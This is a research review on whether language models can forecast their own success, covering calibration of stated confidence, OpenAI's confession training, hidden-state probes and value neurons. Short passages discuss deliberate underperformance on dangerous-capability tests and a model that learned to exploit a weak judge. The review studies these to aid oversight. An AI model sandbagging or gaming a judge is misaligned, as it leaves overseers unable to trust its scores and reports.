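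Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts of success fell as it worked in 97% of runs, and they fell more on average in runs that succeeded (0.46) than in runs that failed (0.38).

Other measurements from 2026 vary widely. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit by the company Toryx, asked models to read values from charts. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then attempt them. The researchers scored the 87 that turned out to be well posed and still open.

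| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts (Sánchez) | Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
| Software changes, reviewed afterwards (Kaddour and colleagues) | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

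Stated confidence varies much less than success does, so overconfidence is worst on hard tasks. The rows involve different models and questions, but *Blind Spots* (2026) found the same pattern when comparing the same models on two sets of command-line tasks. Every model lowered its forecasts on the harder set, but by less than its success rate fell. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, overestimated its success rate by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points.

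The forecasts on the conjectures had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every problem. But they ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the forecasts to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many problems the model would solve. With only nine successes, even the ranking is uncertain. The way the problems were selected may also exaggerate the model's overconfidence, because problems it overrated were more likely to be included.

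On shorter questions, some frontier models do about as well as people. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each had a Brier score of 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on filling gaps in proofs. At GPT-5.2's highest confidence level, the error was 0.008.

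### Where the stated number comes from

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might form an assessment while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They focused on the line break just after the answer. The model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state there cannot depend on a later request for a confidence rating.

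The researchers copied the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer was the same. They then blocked the position that produces the rating from getting information directly from the question and answer, and the rating changed no more often than in a control. When they instead blocked information from the line break, the rating changed about 21% of the time. The model had apparently stored an assessment at the line break before anyone asked for a rating.

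The assessment was more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Each model later received its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

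This gap could arise mechanically. If a model withholds every answer below some confidence threshold, its confidence will perfectly predict whether it answers or withholds, however poorly that confidence tracks the truth. To check, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer, separately from the evidence for it. The case is weaker for models that reason first, because their token probabilities are a poorer measure of the evidence. In four of seven comparisons, these models' stated confidence tracked correctness better than their token probabilities did.

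*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar separation between the doubt a model expresses and how much its answers vary. A single direction in the hidden states controls how much doubt the model expresses, and steering along it changes the wording. The paper compares expressed doubt with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on a third. A model can therefore sound sure while giving a different answer each time.

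### Training a model to admit shortcuts

An overseer can't learn from a percentage how the model got its result. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output after its answer. In this "confession", the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting to a shortcut.

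In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the counts right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases rather than a share of violations, so if the model broke instructions half the time, it would have left 8.8% of its violations unreported. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to confess to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

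OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool, using the same judge to score its answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI argues that an account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a convincing false one. This is plausible for miscounted words, which anyone can check in the text. It is less reassuring for deliberate underperformance, where a false claim of inability may leave the judge nothing to check.

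OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, with limited computation and data. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also raises the concern that confession training changes the same weights that produce the main answers, so the training could affect the behaviour that confessions are supposed to report. The paper instead proposes keeping the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that are switched off while the model answers.

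### Why asking is not enough

A stated estimate is part of the model's output, so training can change it without changing anything else. A developer who penalizes a model for expressing doubt may train it to stop expressing doubt without making it any less uncertain.

Strategic behavior is harder to deal with. A model that plans to fail a test of dangerous skills can forecast a 5% chance of passing and then fail, which earns it an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. Comparing forecasts with outcomes exposes misleading forecasts when the forecaster can't control the outcomes, but this model can fail on purpose. Like a critic's low value, its forecast is accurate but doesn't show whether the model is unable to pass or unwilling to.

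Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence makes it harder for a model to hit a chosen low score on purpose. To score exactly 50% on a test, a model must know which questions it can answer. If it deliberately fails half of them and expects to get the rest right, but manages only 70% of those, it will score 35%. They judged that such undershooting would probably be detectable in 2025 models. Better calibration would remove this obstacle, so training a model to make accurate forecasts has a drawback for oversight as well as a benefit.

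Asking a model for a forecast is cheap and works even when the developer keeps the model's weights secret. In the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, a review with a forecast cost about $0.23 per task. Anyone who knows the outcomes can also measure the forecasts' errors and correct for them. Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. Fitting a simple curve from stated confidence to observed success reduced it to 0.01. But the original forecasts had an AUROC of only 0.58, so most of the corrected ones must lie close to the overall success rate of 35%. They would be accurate on average but nearly useless for identifying the failures.

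Stated confidence may be more useful when combined with a second measure. Ji and colleagues predicted false answers using both expressed doubt and semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. In eight of nine comparisons, the two together did better than either alone. But semantic entropy is also calculated from the model's outputs, so a model that deliberately gave the same wrong answer every time would have low entropy and appear reliable.

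## Can probes read expected success from hidden states?

A probe reads a model's hidden states instead of relying on its stated forecasts. Researchers have built probes that predict success before a model answers, while it reasons, and after it finishes, often with AUROCs of 0.8 or more. It is harder to tell what these probes detect, because a high reading on questions the model gets right may only reflect that the questions are easy.

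### Building a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether a model will solve programming problems, and has eight graded responses to each of 2,000 problems. For each response, the researcher saves the hidden state from one layer at one position, such as the last token of the prompt. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the result is a table with one row per response, 4,096 columns for the hidden state and one column for the pass/fail label.

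A linear probe turns each row h into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights that make p match the labels as closely as possible.

An even simpler probe needs no fitting. In their study of trivia questions, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found a direction, w, by subtraction, as Jiang and colleagues did for their value axis. Here the two averages come from the questions the model answered correctly and those it did not. With μ as the midpoint between them, the score of a new question is

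score = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

A positive score predicts that the model will succeed on the question. The score isn't a probability, so it can be evaluated with AUROC but not for calibration.

The last step is to test the probe on new problems. All eight responses to a problem must go into either the training half or the test half of the data. Otherwise the probe can recognize a problem from training and reproduce its pass rate. Choosing the layer also requires separate data, because the best of 30 layers on the test set will look good partly by luck. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 questions to choose the layer.

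The meaning of a probe's output depends on where in the text the probe reads the hidden state. At the end of the prompt, all eight responses share one hidden state, so the best possible prediction is the prompt's pass rate. Partway through the reasoning, the best prediction is the pass rate among all continuations of the text so far. After the final answer, the outcome is usually settled, so a perfect probe would output 0 or 1 and would be checking the answer instead of forecasting success.

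### Before the model answers

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. They built each model's direction from trivia questions alone and compared it with two alternatives. One was the model's stated confidence. The other was a classifier that never saw the model's hidden states. It received a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model and learned from the trivia results which questions the tested model would get right. The AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, were:

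| Test questions | Text classifier | Stated confidence | Hidden-state direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Countries of cities | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The direction generalized from trivia to other factual questions much better than the text classifier did. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about the model's own knowledge that can't be inferred from a question's wording. But on trivia, the text classifier did better in all five smaller models, for example with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.80 in Llama 3.1 8B. So when the test questions resemble the training questions, a classifier may reach a high AUROC without any information from inside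 the model.

The most extreme scores make sense as measures of confidence. Questions that some models answered with "I don't know" had especially low scores. Some of Mistral 7B's highest-scoring wrong answers about birth years were near misses, such as 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, trained their probe as a value function. The probe is a small two-layer network that reads the hidden state of the language model's last layer. Training moves its prediction at each token towards its prediction at the next one, and its prediction at the final token towards the reward. To estimate a question's difficulty, the researchers apply the trained probe to the question before the model starts its answer.

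A question counted as easy if the model got it right three times out of three. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles text and images, the probe separated easy questions from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.94 on MMBench and 0.93 on ScienceQA, two sets of general questions, but only 0.73 on StrategyQA, which tests commonsense reasoning, and 0.67 on GSM8K. When asked to judge the difficulty itself, the same model scored between 0.45 and 0.52 on all six datasets tested, about as good as guessing. The probe's results on ScienceQA also improved with model size, from 0.90 at 3 billion parameters to 0.95 at 72 billion.

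Zhu and colleagues also ran the method on open-ended tasks with no answer key, using another model's scores as the labels. It worked there too, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.92. Only the labels differ from the GSM8K procedure, so this probe estimates the grader's reward, while the GSM8K probe estimates correctness.

Forecasting success is harder when the model will reason at length before answering. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) studied this with three sets of maths problems. They balanced the data so that half the solutions were correct and guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, to predict success from the problem's wording.

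| Problems | Model | BERT, text only | Probe, before the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 76.4% |
| Chinese school exams | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| Olympiad | Mistral 7B | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Chinese school exams | Mistral 7B | 65.5% | 67.1% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 64.7% |

The probe is the most accurate method in all six rows, but in five of them the text alone accounts for most of its improvement over guessing. On the Olympiad problems with Llama, for instance, the probe is 26 points more accurate than guessing, and BERT, which uses only the text, is 19 points more accurate. Each test set had 1,000 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the smallest gains could be due to chance.

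### While the model reasons

A model trained to reason at length often reaches an answer and then tries again, so one response may contain several intermediate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split such responses into chunks at words like "wait" and "alternatively". Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found the answer in each chunk and compared it with the correct one. The researchers then trained probes to predict whether a chunk's answer was correct from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the chunk. The probes could be two-layer networks, but in many cases a linear probe performed equally well.

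For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on the competition problems in the MATH dataset, and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it was above 0.9 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, but that test had 104 answers to just 25 problems.

The probes' calibration errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across models and datasets. These are much smaller than most errors in models' stated confidence, but the comparison favors the probes because training fits their outputs to observed outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues similarly corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's stated confidence by fitting a curve. Good calibration on similar problems therefore comes partly from the fitting rather than from the model.

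The probes could also predict an answer's correctness before the model wrote it. On MATH, accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a chunk. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway, and 5 points lower just before the end. But about 77% of this model's answers on MATH were correct, so always predicting "correct" would be almost as accurate as the probe at its best. AUROC is a fairer measure, since always predicting "correct" would score only 0.5. The probe's AUROC also rose towards the end of the chunk.

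Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to stop. As soon as the predicted probability for an intermediate answer passed a threshold, they cut the reasoning off and took that answer.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy on MATH | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6% | – |
| Stop when the probe reaches 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop when the probe reaches 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

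They also tried stopping after a fixed number of answers. With a similar number of tokens, that rule reached about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a threshold of 0.8.

Models can apparently develop these signals without going through reinforcement learning themselves. In the study, only QwQ-32B was trained that way, and the R1-Distill models learned by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1. The same kind of probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no training in long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that imitating long reasoning strengthens the signal, but they note that its precise origin is unclear.

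A probe does not always become more accurate as the model reasons. In the experiments by Afzal and colleagues, probe accuracy on Llama's Olympiad solutions was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% after the last, while on its algebra solutions it rose from 60.0% to 69.4%. The biggest rise was on Mistral's algebra solutions, from 64.7% to 80.2%. BERT, which reads only the text, also improved on these, from 60.1% to 71.8%, because when Mistral went wrong, it often remarked that the question or its answer options must contain a mistake. The probe can pick up the same remarks from the hidden states, so part of its improvement may come from information visible in the text.

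*Internal Value Functions*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, uses hidden states to predict how likely a partial solution is to reach the correct answer. This matches the definition of value in the middle of a response. On difficult reasoning benchmarks, the method did as well as or better than separate process reward models, with much less computation. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) report a similar reduction in computation with a probe that predicts whether individual steps are correct. The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters and was trained on labels generated by another model. It matched or beat process reward models more than 700 times its size. Using so little computation would make it practical for an overseer to check every response, not just a sample.

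### A probe for average reward

The most extensive comparison of a probe with a critic comes from Choi and colleagues. Their training method, POISE, needs an estimate of the average reward on each prompt, and a probe supplies it. The probe reads a complete response and receives three kinds of input:

- the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the prompt;
- the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the reasoning;
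- the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, calculated separately for the whole response, the reasoning and the answer. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely.

For Qwen3-4B, the probe is a linear regression that combines 5,123 numbers into one prediction. Larger neural networks did no better overall. The best slightly reduced the average error, but none matched the linear probe's correlation with the measured rewards.

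The label for each response is the average reward of the *other* responses to the same prompt. With K responses and rewards r, the label for response i is

V₋ᵢ = (sum of rⱼ over all j ≠ i) / (K − 1)

In the earlier programming problem, where six of eight responses pass, the label for a passing response is 5/7, or about 0.71, because five of the other seven passed. The label for a failing response is 6/7, or about 0.86. Because the failing response gets the higher label, nothing in the training rewards the probe for detecting the failure. Choi and colleagues state that their probe estimates the value of the prompt and does not verify the reasoning it reads. It could help an overseer find the prompts on which a model tends to fail, but not the responses that are wrong.

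The critic in the comparison started as a copy of the policy, with an added output for the value. Both estimators trained on the same 4,096 examples. Choi and colleagues then compared the estimators' predictions on new prompts with the average reward of eight responses. They measured the average size of the error and the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if rewards increase with predictions in a perfectly straight line and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

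| Policy and task | Critic: error | Critic: correlation | Probe: error | Probe: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths (DAPO-Math) | 0.262 | 0.676 | 0.141 | 0.870 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 0.499 | 0.056 | 0.234 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B, following instructions | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.195 | 0.642 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, maths (DAPO-Math) | 0.241 | 0.495 | 0.206 | 0.661 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, coding | 0.222 | 0.602 | 0.233 | 0.623 |
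| GPT-OSS-120B, using software tools | 0.191 | 0.752 | 0.179 | 0.836 |

Across four policies and five datasets, the probe had the smaller error in 16 of 20 cases and the higher correlation in 18. The results for GPT-OSS-120B suggest that the method is not limited to small models.

However, the critic saw only the prompt, while the probe saw a finished response as well. A response contains many clues to how hard the prompt was. When Choi and colleagues gave the probe one kind of input at a time, the correlations for Qwen3-4B were:

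| Input | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reasoning hidden states | 0.821 |
| Entropy | 0.780 |
| Prompt hidden states | 0.569 |
| Length of the response | 0.494 |

Using only the prompt's hidden states, the probe had a correlation of 0.569, below the critic's 0.676 on DAPO-Math. The two figures may come from slightly different test data, but they give no reason to think the probe would beat a critic with the same information.

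A different doubt is that most of the probe's accuracy seems to be available from entropy and shallow features of the text. Entropy, which is computed from the model's output probabilities, reached 0.780 without any hidden states. The full probe reached 0.834 with hidden states from layer 19, but it still reached 0.807 with those from layer 1, where the model has done very little processing. By contrast, the direction for trivia questions performed poorly in the early layers and best from the middle onwards, as one would expect if the model had to do some computation first.

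A probe also goes out of date, because training changes both the policy's abilities and its hidden states. Choi and colleagues refit theirs at every training step on a store of recent responses. As Qwen3-4B's average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65, the probe's average error stayed between 0.28 and 0.33. The error is this large partly because training samples only two responses per prompt, which makes the targets very noisy. On a prompt with a true pass rate of 80%, even a perfect prediction of 0.8 would differ from a single pass/fail result by 0.32 on average.

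A critic can also keep up with training. In an earlier version of the paper, a critic trained continually on the growing record of responses was slightly more accurate than the probe. The probe's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs less compute. POISE predicts each response's training baseline from the other response to the same prompt, so that the baseline doesn't distort the updates.

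### What else could the probe be reading?

The main objection to all these results is that a probe may respond to the question's difficulty or topic, or to the answer's length, rather than to anything like an assessment of the current attempt. Suppose a model passes nine of ten attempts at an easy problem and one of ten at a hard one. A probe that detects only which problem the model is attempting could output 0.9 for every attempt at the easy problem and 0.1 for every attempt at the hard one, matching both pass rates without distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones.

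Ten passes and ten failures make 100 pairs of one pass and one failure. In 81 pairs, the pass comes from the easy problem and the failure from the hard one, so the probe ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same problem and the probe scores them equally, which counts as half a correct ranking. In the remaining pair, the ranking is wrong. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the probe has no information about which attempts at a given problem succeeded.

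Whether this is a fault depends on the probe's use. A prompt's value is its difficulty for the model in question, so a probe that reads this difficulty before the model answers works as intended. Difficulty for people, or for models in general, is a poorer guide because it would mislead an overseer about a model with unusual strengths. No measure of a question's difficulty can identify the bad responses to a question that the model usually gets right.

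Researchers can separate these possibilities with several controls. Comparing a probe with the text-only classifiers described earlier tests whether it predicts success better than the question's wording alone does. By that test, the direction for factual questions does well on new kinds of question, and the maths probes of Afzal and colleagues improve on the text-only classifiers by a few points.

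A stricter control compares right and wrong responses to the same prompt. The researcher calculates the AUROC separately for each prompt that has both kinds, then averages the results. In the example above, the probe's AUROC would fall from 0.90 to 0.50. Readings taken before the answer can't pass this test, since every response to a given prompt starts from the same hidden state. For later readings, the researcher should also compare responses of similar length, because wrong attempts may run longer.

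The AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues pool answers to different problems, so they don't show whether the probe tracks the correctness of a particular answer or only the difficulty of the problem. The stopping experiment is a better test, because the probe has to choose among successive answers to one problem. But a probe that read only difficulty could also beat a fixed stopping point, by accepting the first answer to every easy problem and letting the model continue on every hard one. The experiment therefore shows that the probe can save tokens, but not how much its output depends on the particular answer.

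Control labels check the probing method. The researcher can shuffle the pass/fail labels at random and retrain the probe. Its AUROC on new prompts should then be about 0.5, and a higher figure suggests that information has leaked from the training data into the test data. A related check replaces the model's hidden states with meaningless ones. Afzal and colleagues cite earlier research in which probes with many training examples did better on random embeddings than on a trained model's. A good score alone therefore doesn't show that the model's training put the information there.

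A control with shuffled labels can't rule out that a probe is reading difficulty, because shuffling also breaks the labels' link to difficulty. To check for this, a researcher can train a second probe on human ratings of how hard the same problems are. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with DeepMath, a set of maths problems with difficulty ratings, and found that the ratings could be read from the models' internal states. A probe for success on maths problems could be relying on the same information. One way to control for this is to test the success probe only among problems with the same rating, where general difficulty can't help it predict success.

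### Where probes transfer and where they fail

Applying a probe to a new subject tests whether it learned something general about success or a peculiarity of its training questions. For each test dataset, the table compares probes trained on a different dataset with probes trained on the same one. The figures for MATH, GSM8K, AIME and logic are for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and come from Zhang and colleagues. The rest come from Zhu and colleagues.

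| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC if trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | AIME | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | Logic puzzles | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| MATH | Logic puzzles | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Logic puzzles | AIME | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| ScienceQA | MMBench | 0.89 | 0.91–0.94 |
| StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | 0.66 | 0.81–0.83 |

Probes transfer well between similar datasets but unreliably between dissimilar ones, and their calibration degrades more than their ranking. The probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers as well as one trained on AIME, but its calibration error there was 0.31. An alarm that triggers below a fixed probability would therefore misfire badly on AIME problems.

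The trivia direction failed most clearly on GSM8K, where its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60 across the six models, and adding more trivia questions didn't help. Directions built from GSM8K questions worked on other GSM8K questions, so the hidden states contain some information about success there that the trivia direction doesn't capture. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that the directions from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, so a high score on one doesn't predict the score on another. A model might keep separate estimates for recalling facts and for calculating. But the researchers think some of the directions capture dataset-specific cues that happen to correlate with correct answers, rather than correctness itself.

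Success in many domains is weaker evidence than transfer between them. Choi and colleagues trained a new probe for each combination of model and dataset. In their main training runs, they used one probe for maths, another for code and a third for everything else. Their results show that researchers can build a useful probe in each domain if they have graded examples from it. An overseer often lacks graded examples for the tasks that matter most, such as long projects whose results are hard to check.

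Probes do not carry over between models either. Zhu and colleagues trained one on Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, where its AUROC was about 0.5. Each model arranges its hidden states in its own way, so a probe's weights for one model are meaningless in another, even if both represent difficulty similarly. Every new model therefore needs its own probe, as does any model that further training has changed much.

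### Readable information may go unused

Even a probe that passes all of these tests shows only that the information is present, and a model can fail to use information it has. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes trained on hidden states, one to read the correct option and the other to read the option the model would choose. The probe for the correct option was right more often than the model was, and the probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate. The hidden states therefore held evidence for the right answer even on some questions the model got wrong.

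Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude from their stopping experiment that the model encodes whether its answers are correct but doesn't fully use that information. The model kept reasoning after the probe had become confident in an answer, and cutting it off reduced accuracy little or not at all. Another explanation is that the model never estimates whether its answer is correct, and the probe builds that estimate from clues such as the difficulty of the problem and how often the same answer has come up. Both explanations predict the same AUROC, so telling them apart requires an intervention such as steering.

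## Does the estimate update step by step, as a value function should?

A question's difficulty stays the same while a model answers it, but the model's chance of success changes with every good or bad step. A reading that tracks those changes is better evidence of a value estimate than one that only separates easy questions from hard ones.

### The temporal-difference error

The temporal-difference error measures how much the expected outcome changes from one step to the next:

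δ = γ·V(next) − V(current)

Here γ is the discount factor, and at the last step the final reward replaces γ·V(next). Suppose γ is 1, a model's estimates after each of the three paragraphs of a solution are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.80, and the answer then earns a reward of 1. The errors are +0.05, +0.45 and +0.20. The second is the largest, so the third paragraph probably contained the main breakthrough.

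The three errors add up to 0.70, the total change from 0.30 to 1, because the estimates in between cancel out. Wang and colleagues rely on the same cancellation when they measure success rates at a few points in a response. The difference between the success rates at two points equals the sum of the token-by-token changes between them.

When γ is 1, the errors of a correct value function also average zero over many continuations from the same point, because the current estimate already includes any predictable change. If the estimate is 0.35 and one continuation in four raises it to 0.80, the other three must lower it to 0.20 on average. The forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected from Claude Opus 4.5 during software tasks fail this test. They dropped in nearly every run, so most of the movement corrected early overconfidence.

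The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, describes experiments in which monkeys' dopamine cells behaved like a temporal-difference error. The cells at first fired more when a monkey received juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired in response to the light instead, and their activity dipped if no juice followed. A temporal-difference error is likewise positive when the light raises the expected reward, near zero when the juice arrives as expected, and negative when it doesn't arrive.

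### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues looked for both value and its step-by-step error in the hidden states of language models. They trained a two-layer value probe by reducing its temporal-difference errors, much as Zhu and colleagues trained theirs. They then ranked the coordinates of the hidden state by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUROC hardly changed even when they removed 99% of the coordinates, which leaves about 36 of the 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. They call the most important coordinates, each a single number in the hidden state, "value neurons" by analogy with the brain.

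The value neurons identified from different sets of questions overlapped far more than random selections would. When 1% of coordinates were selected, two models that other teams had made from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning each shared about 45% of their value neurons with the original, compared with about 1% expected by chance. This suggests that reinforcement learning did not create these neurons.

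A second probe predicts the temporal-difference error itself. To get its targets, Xu and colleagues sampled continuations from the end of each paragraph, measured how often they succeeded, and subtracted each paragraph's success rate from the next one's. They kept only changes larger than 0.3. Some threshold is necessary because the measurements are noisy. With 16 continuations from each of two points and a true success rate of 50% at both, the measured difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.18.

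This probe worked about as well with a small share of the coordinates, which the researchers call "dopamine neurons". In their examples, one coordinate in the fifth layer peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The overall relationship is much weaker than these examples suggest. In Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, one of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across all layers, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A correlation that size puts two paragraphs in the right order roughly 60% of the time. The 0.28 was the best result among four thresholds. With a threshold of 0.1, which keeps many smaller changes, the correlation was 0.15. Individual layers may do better than the average.

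The probe is still useful for guiding a search. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates for the next step, and the researchers kept the one with the highest predicted error. Average accuracy over three models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% with random choice and 67.3% with P(True). But all four candidates start from the same V(current), so the one with the highest δ also has the highest V(next). A good value probe would make the same choice, so the search can't show that the model computes the error separately.

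An overseer who wanted a warning during a response would also need to change the method. Xu and colleagues rescale each coordinate using its average and spread across the whole response, so a reading for an early paragraph depends partly on later text.

### What happens without the value neurons

To test whether the value neurons affect the model's performance, Xu and colleagues set them to zero while running Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo on MATH500. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over interventions in four layers. Setting random coordinates to zero instead left accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing the value neurons left factual recall largely unchanged.

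The latest version of the paper adds comparisons with other coordinates and weights that are known to be unusually important. These results are for the second layer only:

| Set to zero | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2% | 93.0% | 82.2% |
| Coordinates with extremely large values ("massive activations") | 76.0% | 91.6% | 83.0% |
| Coordinates that dominate comparisons between hidden states ("rogue dimensions") | 65.8% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
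| Value neurons | 37.0% | 52.8% | 66.2% |

Two further controls lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. The value neurons are important to the model, but that doesn't establish that they encode value.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the activations is a possible confound. Before each layer processes a hidden state, the model divides it by its overall magnitude. If one coordinate is 100 and the other 3,583 are about 1, setting the large one to zero makes all the others look almost twice as large to the next layer. The resulting damage would not depend on what the large coordinate represented. In a control, removing massive activations did no harm on MATH500, which makes the simplest version of this explanation less likely. A closer control would remove coordinates that match the value neurons in number and typical size.

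The researchers also acknowledge that the selection may be unstable. They sampled one response per question, and a second sample would change some of the pass/fail labels and perhaps the coordinates that the probe selects. The overlap between datasets and related models is some evidence of stability, but it is easy to exceed the overlap expected from random selection. Almost any probe could select coordinates with large or highly variable values, in every dataset and in every descendant of the same model. A more informative test would compare the selected coordinates with those selected by a probe for something unrelated, such as the language of the prompt.

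The contrast with factual recall is also hard to interpret because recall needs only a short answer. Suppose the intervention gives each token a 0.2% chance of containing a mistake that ruins the answer. A five-token answer would then avoid such mistakes 99% of the time, but a 500-token solution would avoid them only 37% of the time. General damage could therefore look like a specific loss of reasoning. Losing a value estimate should mainly affect decisions such as when to abandon an approach, and a fall in accuracy doesn't measure those decisions.

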